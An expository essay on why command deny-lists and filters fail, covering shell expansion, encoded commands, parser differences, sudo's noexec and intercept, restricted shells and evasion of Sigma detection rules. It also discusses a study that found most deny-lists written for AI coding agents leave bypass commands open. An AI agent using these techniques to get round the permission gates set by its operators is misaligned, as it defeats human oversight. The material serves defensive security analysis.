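The table simplifies the order of expansion. The shell fully expands the first word before the others, because a few commands change how it treats their arguments. If the first word expands to nothing, the shell tries the next word as the command name. A filter therefore can't always tell from the text which word names the command.

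Expansion can also run programs. In `echo "It is now $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` and puts its output into the sentence before `echo` starts. A filter that searches the line for the whole word "date" blocks it, but a filter that checks only the first word allows it because `echo` is harmless.

In a script, the standard requires the shell to run each complete command before it splits the next one into tokens. An early line can set a variable that a later line uses, or create a file whose name matches a later pattern. Anyone who checks the whole script in advance has to work out what the early lines will do before they can interpret the later ones. Jeannerod and colleagues' script, whose meaning depended on an alias, is one example.

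### Respelling, run-time values and encoded content

Obfuscation means writing a command so that its text looks different but its effect stays the same. People often do this without trying to hide anything. For example, build scripts commonly refer to the compiler through a variable so that users can choose which compiler to use.

The mildest form is respelling, which changes only quoting characters that the shell will remove. For example, `"date" -u` and `date -u` run the same program. The shell also accepts quotation marks around part of a word, so the letters of a name can be separated in the typed text. If each letter can be left bare or quoted in any of three ways, a four-letter name has 4⁴ = 256 spellings. A filter can reduce them all to the same canonical form from the text alone if it follows the shell's quoting rules exactly.

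When a command uses values set at run time, its text doesn't contain enough information to show what will run. `$clock` could stand for any program. A gate inside the shell can look up the variable, but a nested command's output may depend on the time, a file or a remote server. To find out what the nested command will print, the gate would have to run it before deciding whether to allow it, and the output might differ when the shell runs it again. A gate can still send every line with an unresolved expansion for review, but this interrupts a lot of ordinary work.

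Encoded content passes through all of the shell's steps unchanged. Someone converts instructions into another notation, such as Base64, a common one that writes any data using 64 ordinary characters. The command line passes the encoded text to a program that decodes it and sends the result to an interpreter. The shell treats the encoded text as data, so the text still looks meaningless after the shell has removed all the quotation marks.

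Some encodings also leave no pattern to search for. XOR encoding combines each byte of a text with a byte of a key, and applying the same key again restores the text. If the key is as long as the text, the result can be any string of that length, so a pattern that matched every XOR encoding of `date` would match every four-byte string. A one-byte key gives only 256 results, few enough for a scanner to try them all.

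Checking each part of a command line separately doesn't help against encoded content. Take a line with three parts: one prints some encoded text, the next decodes it, and the last is an interpreter that runs whatever it receives. Printing text is harmless. Mail programs decode attachments all day, and plenty of installation instructions tell users to pass text to an interpreter. None of the parts contains "date". If a gate refuses a line only when some rule *r* matches a part, it computes

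*r*(*c*₁) or *r*(*c*₂) or *r*(*c*₃),

which is false whenever all three parts are acceptable alone. But the line's effect comes from the parts working in sequence, each on what the one before it produced.

A gate could instead block commands that combine a decoder with an interpreter. That catches some cases, but one command can save the decoded text to a file and another can run the file an hour later. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes a simpler case, a short script that downloads a web page and runs some of its content. So many legitimate scripts look like this that a pattern for it would raise too many false alarms. The content the script will run isn't yet on the machine when a scanner reads the script.

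### When two programs read the same input differently

A filter that tries to undo alternate spellings of a command has to parse the line itself, so it is reliable only where its parsing matches the shell's.

The same problem affects network protocols, databases and digital certificates. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) explains that programs implementing the same standard often speak "mutually intelligible dialects", meaning they agree on normal messages but interpret unusual ones differently. Nobody notices the differences because honest senders rarely produce unusual messages, but attackers look for them.

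The main example concerns the certificates that prove a website's identity. An authority signs a certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name on it. Some authorities' software read the name as text of a stated length, which could include a zero byte, while some browsers treated a zero byte as the end of the name. An attacker could therefore request a certificate for a name made up of another company's address, a zero byte and the attacker's own domain. The authority read the full name, found that it belonged to the attacker's domain and signed the certificate. The browser stopped at the zero byte and accepted the certificate as the other company's. Both programs followed reasonable conventions for storing text, and the attack worked only because those conventions differed.

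Sassaman and colleagues find such cases by giving two programs the same input in the same state and comparing the structures they build from it. The same method also reveals differences between shells. The line in the table works in Bash, but zsh doesn't normally split a variable's value into words, so it would look for a program named `date -r`, including the space, and fail.

The standard doesn't remove these differences, and in many places it explicitly leaves the result "unspecified". In notes to an earlier edition, The Open Group explains that older shells handled one form of variable expansion inconsistently, and that the wording was meant to reconcile them "without breaking too many applications". Shells also add steps. Bash, for example, expands lists in braces before any other expansion, according to the *Bash Reference Manual*. The standard permits an extra expansion at that point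 but leaves its form to each shell. To interpret a line exactly as the shell will, a gate's author has to know which shell will run it and with what settings.

Could a program check whether two parsers agree? In the theory of formal languages, a grammar *G* is a set of rules, and *L*(*G*) is the set of all inputs that fit them. The simplest form of the question is whether *L*(*G*) = *L*(*H*) for two grammars *G* and *H*. The answer depends on how powerful the grammars are:

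- Context-free grammars describe text whose parts can nest, as brackets do. Some of them are deterministic, meaning that a parser with a simple stack for memory can read the text from left to right and never has a choice of next move. For any two deterministic context-free grammars, a method exists that always gives the right answer.
- For context-free grammars in general, and for anything more powerful, no method can always give the right answer.

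A deny-list is complete only if the set of commands it refuses contains *W*, the set of commands that produce the unwanted effect. Sassaman and colleagues note that whether one set contains another is undecidable even when both are defined by deterministic context-free grammars. There is a method for checking whether simple text patterns cover a context-free set, but *W* isn't context-free for a real shell, because what a line does depends on aliases, variables, files and the programs it starts.

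Like Rice's theorem, these results rule out only a general method, so someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. A single input can show that they disagree. But two parsers can accept the same inputs and still interpret them differently, as Bash and zsh do with `$clock`, so even a proof that *L*(*G*) = *L*(*H*) wouldn't make a gate safe.

Sassaman and colleagues apply the argument to intrusion-detection systems, which have to read input the same way as the program they protect. They conclude that adding such a monitor to a weak system isn't a viable solution, though they accept that it may at first help somewhat against well-known attacks. This conclusion is fair for a monitor meant to stop an adversary, but too harsh for a deny-list that only has to catch accidental mistakes.

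One remedy is to use the protected program's own parser. Dejector, a tool for checking database queries, takes the grammar that the PostgreSQL database uses and cuts it down to the rules that known good queries need. It rejects any query that the reduced grammar can't produce. Several similar tools used a grammar from elsewhere, and their makers didn't prove that it matched the database's. A checker that assumes one byte per character, for instance, could accept a query that PostgreSQL would split in a different place because it reads several bytes as one character. Dejector, however, depends on one particular revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

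A gate could use a shell's parser in the same way. That would handle different spellings of the same command, but parsing doesn't reveal what a variable will contain or what a later program will decode.

### Checking code when it reaches the interpreter

Another remedy is to check the command later, after other programs have rewritten it. Sudo does this to some extent, since it checks a command after the user's shell has processed it, but encoded text in an argument is still encoded when sudo reads it.

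Windows has two features that inspect code later still, when it reaches an interpreter. Both work with PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell and scripting language.

Microsoft describes a long contest between virus scanners and the people who write malicious scripts. A scanner searches for a known piece of text, so malware writers split that text into two strings and have the script join them. Scanners then learn to imitate the joining, which is fragile because most languages have many ways to join strings. When malware writers switch to Base64, scanners learn to decode it. Malware writers then switch to XOR, which is generally beyond what scanners can imitate. Scanner makers respond by writing patterns for the disguise instead of the contents, and Microsoft says such patterns make up the vast majority of its signatures for malicious scripts. According to Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting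 Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell V5* (2015), a scanner can't recover the hidden code unless it can emulate the scripting language.

The Antimalware Scan Interface, or AMSI, relies on the interpreter to do that work. A script may decode itself several times, but it eventually has to give the interpreter code it can run. Just before running that code, the interpreter sends it to the machine's security software, which returns a verdict. This also works for code that someone types at the prompt or that exists only in memory, which a file scanner would miss. text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024) points out that any application can request a scan and any security product can provide one.

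According to Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows*, once an administrator turns on script-block logging, PowerShell records the content of every script block it processes, whether a person typed the code or another program supplied it. A script block is a piece of PowerShell code that the interpreter handles as a unit. If a script decodes some text and runs it, the decoded text is logged as a separate block. Logging doesn't stop anything from running, so it helps only if a person or program reads the log.

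The log can also become a target, because scripts sometimes contain passwords. Microsoft recommends encrypting the entries if administrators use the log for anything beyond diagnosis. Administrators also have to check the right log, since PowerShell 7 writes to a different one from the older Windows PowerShell 5.1, which Microsoft's *about_Logging* covers. Despite these drawbacks, some organisations require script block logging as standard. A security baseline for Windows Server 2025, reproduced in EventSentry's *Windows Server 2025 PowerShell script block logging must be enabled*, rates its absence as a medium-severity fault.

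The code that finally reaches the PowerShell interpreter is no longer encoded, because PowerShell can't run Base64 until something decodes it. But it can still be disguised in other ways, so Microsoft's description of it as "plain, un-obfuscated code" is only partly true. PowerShell's quoting rules allow names to be respelled, and its variables can hold values that exist only once the code runs. When a script block calls a program through a variable, the log entry for that block shows the variable's name but not the program's.

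Microsoft Office checks macros, the small programs inside documents, while they run. It records the system functions a macro calls and the data the macro passes to them. If the macro calls a function that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses it and sends the recent record to the security software. If the software classifies the macro as malicious, Office closes the session. The record contains the actual values passed to each function, however the macro's author spelled or encoded them. But a macro that avoids every function on the high-risk list doesn't trigger the check.

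| Where the check happens | Respelling | Run-time values | Encoded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed line, before the shell | Readable if the gate follows the shell's rules exactly | Unknown | Still encoded |
| Program and arguments, after the shell (sudo) | Resolved | Resolved | Still encoded |
| Code reaching PowerShell (script-block logging) | Resolved for the outer shell, but not for PowerShell's own syntax | Unknown unless PowerShell runs the value as code | Decoded |
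| High-risk call by an Office macro (AMSI) | Resolved | Resolved | Decoded |

AMSI covers only programs that call it. These include PowerShell, Office, Windows's older script hosts and .NET, the framework on which many Windows programs run. Microsoft says that AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl, so an attacker who can choose the interpreter can use one that AMSI doesn't cover. Microsoft also says that Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, uses AMSI only when script scanning is on. Even in supported programs, ways around AMSI are well enough known that defenders look for signs of them, as Trend Micro's *Detecting Windows AMSI Bypass Techniques* describes.

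The security software still judges code by its knowledge of malicious code, which text/plain calls "threat intelligence". If the software doesn't recognise code as malicious, the code runs. AMSI therefore gives a deny-list much better text to match against, but it doesn't make the list complete. Microsoft's *Security features* names two PowerShell features that meet the company's criteria for security fixes, and both depend on App Control for Business, which lets only trusted programs run. AMSI and script-block logging are not among the features named.

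## What happens when a permitted program starts another one?

Sudo checks a command after the user's shell has processed it, so quotation marks and variables don't hide which program will run. But that program can then start others, which sudo doesn't check or log by default, according to Debian's copy of the *sudoers* manual page. A filter that checks typed command lines also misses programs started this way.

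### How one program starts another

On Linux and similar systems, a process usually starts another program in two steps, called fork and exec. Fork creates a copy of the process, called the child, with the same open files, environment variables and user identity as its parent. The child then calls exec, which replaces the program it is running with one from another file. The parent can keep working or wait for the child to finish.

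An exec request contains a file's path, a list of arguments and the environment variables, but not a command line. Any process can make the request, with or without a shell, so a gate that checks only typed lines doesn't check it.

Suppose a user has saved a script called `report`, which contains only the line `date -u`. The administrator's filter still refuses any line containing the word "date". The user types `sh report`, where `sh` is a shell.

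1. The filter finds no "date" in `sh report` and passes the line to the user's shell.
2. The user's shell forks, and the child execs `sh` with `report` as its argument.
3. `sh` opens the file and reads `date -u`.
4. `sh` forks, and its child execs `/usr/bin/date` with `-u`.
5. `date` prints the time.

The operating system started two programs, but the filter checked only the line that led to the first. It would have blocked a typed command that wrote "date" into the script, but the user could have written the script in an editor. AI agents commonly create files with an editing tool that bypasses the shell.

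The gate could search script files too, and that would catch `report`. But a script can call another script, or run a file that doesn't exist until the script is already running. Someone can also change a script after the gate has read it.

### Programs that launch other programs

Many ordinary programs start others as part of their normal operation. They differ in where they get the child program's name, which determines whether a gate can find that name in the command line.

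| Kind of permitted program | Where the child's name comes from | Is the name in the typed line? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters, such as shells and Python | A script file, or instructions given as an argument | Only if the instructions are in the line and not encoded |
| Editors and pagers with a shell feature | What the user types after the program has started | No |
| Build tools and package managers | Files in the project or in a downloaded package | No |
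| Utilities that run a helper program | An option, a settings file or an environment variable | Only if an option names it |

A pager shows long text one screen at a time. Many pagers and editors let the user run a command without leaving the program, a feature known as a shell escape. Sudo's manual lists mail and terminal programs as other common programs with shell escapes.

Build tools compile source code by following instructions in a project file, which can include any command. Package managers often run scripts bundled with the software they install. In both cases, the person who types the command may never have read what it runs. Most programs started by other programs are ordinary. For example, a search tool may run a chosen program on every file it finds, and an archiving tool may use a separate program for compression.

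A rule could block all of these programs, but a developer can hardly work without a build tool or an interpreter. Sudo's manual suggests avoiding commands that let users run arbitrary programs, but calls this "often unworkable" because so many programs offer shell escapes.

### Malware that uses programs already on the machine

Security researchers call an attacker's use of a machine's own programs "living off the land". *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero et al., 2021) measured how often Windows malware does this. It counted any program with a recognised legitimate use that the malware ran to do harm or as a step towards doing harm.

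The researchers collected 31,805,549 samples from nine datasets, including 740,679 harmless programs for comparison. For about half the samples, they obtained reports from VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, describing what each one did in a test environment. They searched these reports for system programs that the samples had started, excluding any that the test environment itself had started.

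On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware used at least one system program in this way, with individual datasets ranging from 5.42% to 12.72%. Large malware families could have distorted the average, so the researchers also built a balanced set of 237,288 samples, and 9.6% of those did so. The rate was higher, 26.26%, for malware from advanced persistent threats, which are groups that pursue chosen targets over a long period, often on behalf of a state. The samples from these groups came from published investigations, so they may over-represent attacks that analysts found interesting.

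Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a test environment, so the researchers consider their figures a lower bound. They also didn't measure attackers who type commands by hand, but they did count minor uses, such as running a network tool just to cause a delay. The 9.41% is therefore not the share of malware that could get past a command gate. The use closest to the `report` example is launching other code through a system program. This was the most common purpose in one large malware dataset and in the harmless programs they compared it with.

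Less than 2% of the recorded uses relied on a program's side effects or other non-standard behavior. In the rest, the program did what its makers intended, so fixing flaws in these programs would prevent few of the attacks.

Blocking all such launches would also stop legitimate software, since 2.05% of the harmless samples made them. If one program in 1,000 on a network is malicious and the average rates apply, then among a million programs the block would stop about 94 of the 1,000 malicious ones and about 20,500 harmless ones, or roughly 218 harmless programs for every malicious one.

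Barr-Smith and colleagues also tested ten antivirus products by launching a remote-control program through each of six system programs. The products detected 4 of the 60 attempts. The researchers told the vendors and repeated the attempts nine months later, and the products then detected 25. For those 25, the researchers disguised or replaced the remote-control program but left the system program's command line unchanged, and 19 of the attempts succeeded again. Most of the new detections had evidently matched the particular code in the test, not the way the system program launched it. Some vendors said that a broader rule would cause too many false alarms. The tests date from around 2020, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the products.

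### Complete mediation

The principle of complete mediation explains what went wrong with `report`. Saltzer and Schroeder state it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They say it must hold during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

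If the object is the `date` program, each attempt to run it is an access. The filter checks only attempts typed at the prompt, so nothing checks the access when `sh` runs `date` from the script.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around the object, with a guard at the only door. Their simplest example is hardware that checks every reference a program makes to memory against two numbers, a base and a bound. With a base of 5,000 and a bound of 1,000, the program can use only the 1,000 memory locations starting at 5,000. The hardware checks each reference no matter how the program calculated the address. Only the supervisor, the trusted program in charge of the machine, can change the two numbers.

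A check at the command prompt can be bypassed because programs can start other programs without going through it. A check on exec inside the operating system is much closer to the hardware example, because the operating system has to carry out the request whether it comes from a shell, an editor or a build tool.

Even that check protects only the object the administrator chose. To keep exam candidates from finding out the time, the administrator would have to restrict access to the time itself, not just to `date`, because an interpreter such as Python can read the computer's clock without running that program.

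The principle is also a reason not to store approvals. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by storing the result of a check. A gate might store the user's approval of `sh report` when the script only lists some files. If someone later adds `date -u` to the script, the typed command stays the same, so the gate will allow it even though the user never saw the added line.

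Saltzer and Schroeder say their principles work best as warnings, not as absolute rules. A gate that violates this principle may still prevent accidents. But their definition of protection excludes features that only prevent mistakes, and they say it would be wrong to claim that a system with only such features "provide[s] any security".

### The confused deputy

Sometimes a system does check an access but permits it because the program has more authority than the person directing it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

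Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX and gave it permission to write to any file there, so that it could record statistics about its own use in one of them. Customers could also have the compiler write debugging information to a file of their choice. The company's billing file was also in SYSX, and one customer named it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

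The compiler had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and Tymshare's authority to write the statistics. When it opened a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using, so the operating system accepted either. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

Hardy considered having the compiler refuse the billing file by name, which would have been a deny-list with one entry. But the SYSX directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever the company added another. Refusing the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare instead added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

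A build tool can be a confused deputy in much the same way. It runs with the authority of the developer who starts it, including access to private files, but the project's author decides which commands it runs. If the project came from a stranger, the stranger's commands run with the developer's authority. The operating system checks only whether the developer's process is permitted to make each request, not who chose the command.

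Complete mediation would not have protected Tymshare's billing records, because the operating system already checked the access. Likewise, a gate could check every child process and still fail if it permitted anything that an approved build tool started. Its decision would also need to depend on whose instructions the tool was following.

Hardy's solution was capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it, because naming the file wouldn't give access to it.

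When Hardy wrote this, he worked for Key Logic, which made a capability-based operating system, so he had a stake in his claims that it was small and performed well. His explanation of the compiler's mistake doesn't depend on those claims. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different, but that alone doesn't establish that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack.

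### How sudo controls child processes

Sudo's noexec setting stops a program from starting any others, while its intercept setting checks each one the program tries to start. An administrator can turn on either for particular commands.

On most systems, noexec works by replacing the functions that programs use to start other programs:

1. Before starting the permitted program, sudo sets an environment variable that names a special library, a file of shared functions.
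2. When the program starts, the system loads this library ahead of the standard one.
3. When the program calls a standard function to start another program, it gets the library's version, which refuses.

This doesn't work on a statically linked program, which contains its own copies of the functions instead of loading them from a library. It also doesn't cover programs built for another system that run through an emulator. On Linux, sudo instead sets a filter in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The filter blocks the request to start another program, no matter where the requesting program got its functions.

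Noexec suits a pager, which can show a file without starting another program, but it would make most build tools useless. The administrator also has to know which programs need it. The example rules in sudo's manual apply noexec to three pagers in `/usr/bin/`, so the user "jill", who may run almost anything in that directory, can't open a shell from them. This list of programs with shell escapes is itself an incomplete deny-list, because it omits editors, even though the manual elsewhere gives an editor in `/usr/bin/` as a program that needs noexec.

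Intercept allows child processes but checks each one against sudo's rules. It has two methods, and the administrator can choose between them.

With the dso method, sudo loads a library as it does for noexec, but the replacement functions contact sudo instead of refusing. Sudo checks the new command against its rules, logs the result, and allows or denies the command. This method misses the same statically linked and emulated programs. Most systems also ignore the added library when they start a set-user-ID program, which runs with its owner's powers instead of the user's. Sudo therefore refuses by default to run such programs under intercept.

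The other method, trace, is available only on Linux. The kernel pauses a process when it tries to execute another program, and sudo checks that program and its arguments before letting the process continue. Trace covers statically linked programs but misses a less common system call for starting programs, which noexec does cover. Debuggers don't work under trace because they rely on the same kernel feature to control other programs.

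| Control | When a program tries to start another | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Noexec with a library | The replacement function refuses | Statically linked and emulated programs |
| Noexec on Linux | The kernel refuses | Anything the program does without starting another |
| Intercept with dso | The replacement function gets a decision from sudo | Statically linked and emulated programs |
| Intercept with trace | The kernel pauses the process while sudo decides | One type of request to start a program |

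Every row shares the gap listed for noexec on Linux. A program with the administrator's powers can still overwrite important files itself, according to sudo's manual. Intercept also can't check commands that are built into a shell, because the shell runs them without starting another program.

A malicious program might also change the arguments in the short delay between intercept's check and the start of the new program. Since version 1.9.12, the trace method has checked the arguments again after the exec but before the new program can do anything, while the dso method has no second check.

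If the administrator applied intercept to `sh`, with rules that permit everything except `/usr/bin/date`, sudo would normally block `date` when the script tried to run it. But it would permit a copy called `today`, because intercept checks child commands against the same rules as the original command. In the manual's example, the user "chuck" may run all commands under intercept. Every child command matches that rule, so in practice intercept only logs what he runs.

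For editors, sudo's manual recommends sudoedit instead. Sudo makes a temporary copy of the protected file and runs the editor on it with the user's own permissions. When the user finishes, sudo copies the contents back. This avoids Hardy's problem because the editor never gets the administrator's authority, so a shell opened from it doesn't either.

Sudo itself still has that authority when it writes the file back. A user who can change the directory containing the file might replace the file with a link to another one, which sudo could then overwrite. Recent versions block edits to files in such directories by default.

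### Restricted shells

Bash's restricted mode does its checks in the shell. According to GNU's *The Restricted Shell*, it stops users from changing directory, changing PATH, running commands whose names contain a slash, and sending output to a file with the shell's redirection operators. Together these restrictions can confine a user to the programs in a few chosen directories.

Suppose a restricted shell's PATH contains only one directory, which holds a few harmless utilities and a pager. The user can't run `date` because it isn't in that directory. The shell also rejects `/usr/bin/date`, because it contains a slash, and any attempt to change PATH. But if the pager has a shell escape, the user can start an ordinary shell from it and run `/usr/bin/date` there. The new shell doesn't inherit the original shell's restrictions, whereas a sandboxed process's children do inherit its limits.

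When a user runs a command that is a shell script, Bash by design turns off the restrictions in the shell it starts for that script. An administrator can therefore offer a carefully written script that does one task the user couldn't do directly. But if the user can add or edit scripts, the restrictions achieve very little.

Bash also applies the restrictions only after reading its startup files, so commands in those files run unrestricted. A user who can edit those files can run anything at the next login.

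GNU leaves it to administrators to close these gaps. It warns that commands with shell escapes are particularly vulnerable, and recommends preventing the restricted shell from running scripts and moving the user after login to a directory that isn't their home directory and that they can't write to. Administrators should also remove environment variables that change how commands behave, such as those that choose an editor or pager, since a permitted program may start whatever program these variables name.

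A development version of *The Restricted Shell* adds a warning about symbolic links in the user's new directory. A command that appears to write to a local file may follow such a link and change a file outside the directory. O'Reilly's *Restricted Shells* observes that restricted shells are hard to set up correctly, so few people use them.

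## How often do deny-lists in use fail, and what did their makers do?

Renamed programs, rewritten text and child processes can get past a deny-list. Chen and Lin measured how many of the lists that programmers had written for AI agents have such gaps, and a German research group did something similar for the rules that companies use to detect intruders. The makers of two Java libraries learned about the gaps in their own lists from repeated vulnerability reports, and eventually switched to allow-lists.

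### How the agent lists were tested

Chen and Lin searched GitHub for project settings that contain deny-lists for Claude Code, OpenCode or Codex. They found 24,453 projects with lists for Claude Code and took a random 1,000 to keep the running time down. They also used 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight each. (The preprint's introduction mentions 1,731 lists, but the rest of it uses 1,709.)

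Most of the projects are little known. On GitHub, 1,629 have fewer than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and only 11 have 1,000 or more.

The study covers seven file operations: reading a file to the screen, writing to it, creating it, deleting it, copying it, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. A program called ShellSieve looks for commands that perform them:

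1. ShellSieve collects the commands that the deny-lists block, along with every program in the standard directories of a test machine running Debian 13.5.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each command's documentation. It proposes arguments with which the command might perform one of the seven operations without help from any other command.
3. ShellSieve runs the proposed command in a sandbox and checks the result. For reading, it puts a unique marker in a file and searches the output for it. For deletion, it checks that the file has gone.
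4. If the check fails, the model sees the error and can revise its proposal, up to five times.
5. ShellSieve compares the operations that each list blocks with those that unblocked commands can perform. Any command in the overlap is a bypass.

Language models sometimes invent options that don't exist, but because of the trial run in step 3, every bypass in the results worked at least once. The whole search took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an adversary could easily afford.

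### What the lists left open

Chen and Lin found that among deny-lists that block at least one way of performing an operation, 69.0% to 98.6% leave another way open, depending on the operation.

The abstract describes this range as the share of deny-lists that are fragile, which is slightly misleading because each percentage refers to a different group of lists. For example, the figure for copying excludes lists that have no rule against any copying command. The preprint gives no overall figure for how many of the 1,709 lists have at least one gap.

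Chen and Lin also counted how many commands an author would have to add to block each operation completely on the test machine.

| Operation | Fewest commands missing | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

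None of the minimums is zero, so the table evidently leaves out lists that were already complete.

The row for reading is the most striking. A careful author who forgets one way in a hundred would miss about two out of 200. The real authors missed 217 on average, and even the best of the incomplete lists missed 200. They had written down only a handful of familiar commands, as one would expect from lists with about eight rules.

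For permission changes, by contrast, the average list needs only three more commands, which someone could add in a minute, at least for that one machine. Chen and Lin write that even the operations that are easier to block are far from a one-line fix, but their examples are writing and creating, which need almost a hundred additions each. The average list needs 180 more commands to block every operation it targets, and the worst needs 603.

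At least 44.4% of lists were incomplete at every level of popularity, and at least 46.2% were incomplete for every agent. The projects with the most stars did best for four of the seven operations. Well-known projects may have better lists, but the top group has only 11 projects. If the 44.4% comes from that group, it must be four lists out of nine, so a single list could change it by 11 percentage points.

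### Did the authors forget, or leave commands out on purpose?

Chen and Lin tested three possible reasons why a deny-list might omit a command. The list's makers may not know the command exists, they may leave it off because people need it for other work, or its apparent purpose may keep them from noticing what else it can do. Chen and Lin conclude that the data support the first two explanations and rule out the third, but their tests don't really establish any of this.

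To test whether ignorance explained the bypasses, they ranked commands using a survey of what Debian users install, and found that less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses. The paper contradicts itself about deletion, saying in one sentence that popularity is essentially uninformative there and in the next that the pattern holds for all seven operations. It reports only the lowest p-value, about one in a million, so we can't judge the weakest of the seven results. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real relationship.)

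A more basic problem with the test is that a command apparently counts as a bypass if it gets past any one of the lists. With so many short lists, almost every command that can perform an operation will be missing from at least one of them. The result may therefore show only that obscure commands can often read or create files. That is useful to someone writing a list, but it is weak evidence of what the people who wrote these lists knew.

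To test for deliberate omission, Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that perform several of the operations with 109 that perform only one. The versatile commands got past a median of 664 lists, and the others a median of 281. If you pick one command at random from each group, the versatile one gets past more lists about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006).

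But a command that can both read and delete files can get past lists that target reading and lists that target deletion, so it would get past more lists even if every author had forgotten it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether authors forgot the command or left it out on purpose. This matters when repairing a list, because a forgotten command can be added, but blocking one that was left out because colleagues use it all day would stop their work.

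The two groups contain only 144 commands in total, yet a list needs 217 on average to block file reading. Either the comparison excludes many commands, or the 217 counts some programs more than once, with different arguments. Chen and Lin don't explain which. If programs are counted more than once, a list author willing to block whole programs would have fewer entries to add.

To test for hidden abilities, Chen and Lin used short, community-written summaries of each command's common uses. Among commands whose summary mentions an operation, 40.1% were bypasses for it, compared with 5.7% of the rest. They infer that the commands deny-list authors miss are mostly "documented in plain sight".

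This doesn't follow, because 40.1% and 5.7% are shares of the commands in each group, not of the bypasses. If the summaries of 50 commands mention an operation and those of 1,000 others don't, the 50 would supply about 20 bypasses and the 1,000 about 57. The group whose summaries don't mention the operation supplies more bypasses if it is over seven times as large as the other group. For file reading, where the rates are 45.0% and 15.3%, three times as large is enough. This is quite possible, because a standard Linux system has many hundreds of commands, most of which nobody would describe as a way to print a file. The summaries are a good place to start looking for missing entries, but a search limited to commands whose summaries mention the operation could miss many bypasses.

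### Is the estimate too low or too high?

Chen and Lin call their results a lower bound, because the model may not produce every way to perform an operation. They also tested only one Debian system, and a developer who installs more software will usually have more ways to perform the same operation. They left out network effects because testing those would have required simulated servers. A command that sends a private file to a stranger's machine therefore counts only if it also performs one of the seven file operations.

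Other features of the study also raise the figures. ShellSieve infers what an author wanted to block, and it groups commands into broad operations. For example, it counts deleting a single file and wiping a whole directory as the same operation. An author who wants to block only the wiping may therefore appear to have missed dozens of commands.

Some lists may also count as targeting operations their authors never considered. Chen and Lin acknowledge that a list meant to stop code from running will count as a list against creating or deleting files, since code can do both. By the same reasoning, a rule against a download program counts as a rule against creating files, even if its author was only worried about the network. Such a list will almost certainly miss other ways to create files.

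The number of ways to perform an operation on the test machine is therefore probably a true lower bound, unless some were counted twice. The actual share of lists that fail to do what their authors wanted could be lower or higher than the figures given. The evidence is strongest for lists like one that Chen and Lin examine in detail. It blocks six common ways of printing a file of secret settings, and it is hard to imagine that its author wanted to allow the others.

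### Detection rules written by specialists

*You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) examined rules that security specialists write and a large community reviews, so it helps test whether hasty writing alone explains why these lists are poor.

Large organisations collect records of logins, program starts and other events from their computers in one central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management). Like other intrusion-detection rules, SIEM rules raise an alert but don't block anything. Many organisations use rules from Sigma, a public collection. Attackers can read these rules too, and test an attack against them before using it.

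Uetz and colleagues examined all 292 Sigma rules for program starts on Windows, which made up 41% of the collection as it stood on 4 February 2021. For each rule, they tried to run the attack it describes on a Windows 10 machine and confirm that the rule matched. They then looked for a different command line that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any other.

| Outcome | Rules | Share |
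|---|---|---|
| Completely evaded | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evaded | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion seemed possible, but not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Rule was faulty | 12 | 4% |
| Remainder | 100 | 34% |

A rule counts as partly evaded if it has several alternative patterns and the researchers could avoid some but not all of them. They left 51 cases open because they couldn't get the software involved, which was mostly malware, or because a firm answer would have taken too long. At least 44% of the rules were evadable, or 62% if all the open cases were too.

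The 12 faulty rules failed to detect what they were written to detect. Such faults are easy to overlook because a rule that never matches doesn't bother anyone.

All the evasions came from five kinds of change to the command line. The table shows each kind used against an imaginary rule that searches a Linux `date` command for an exact piece of text.

| Kind of change | Text the rule searches for | Equivalent command that it misses |
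|---|---|---|
| Inserting characters that have no effect | `date -u` | `date "-u"` |
| Substituting a synonym | `date -u` | `date --utc` |
| Omitting unnecessary characters | `date --universal` | `date --univ` |
| Reordering the arguments | `date -u -R` | `date -R -u` |
| Writing a value in another notation | `date -u -d 1970-01-01` | `date -u -d @0` |

In the last row, `-d` tells `date` which moment to show, and `@0` means zero seconds after the start of 1970.

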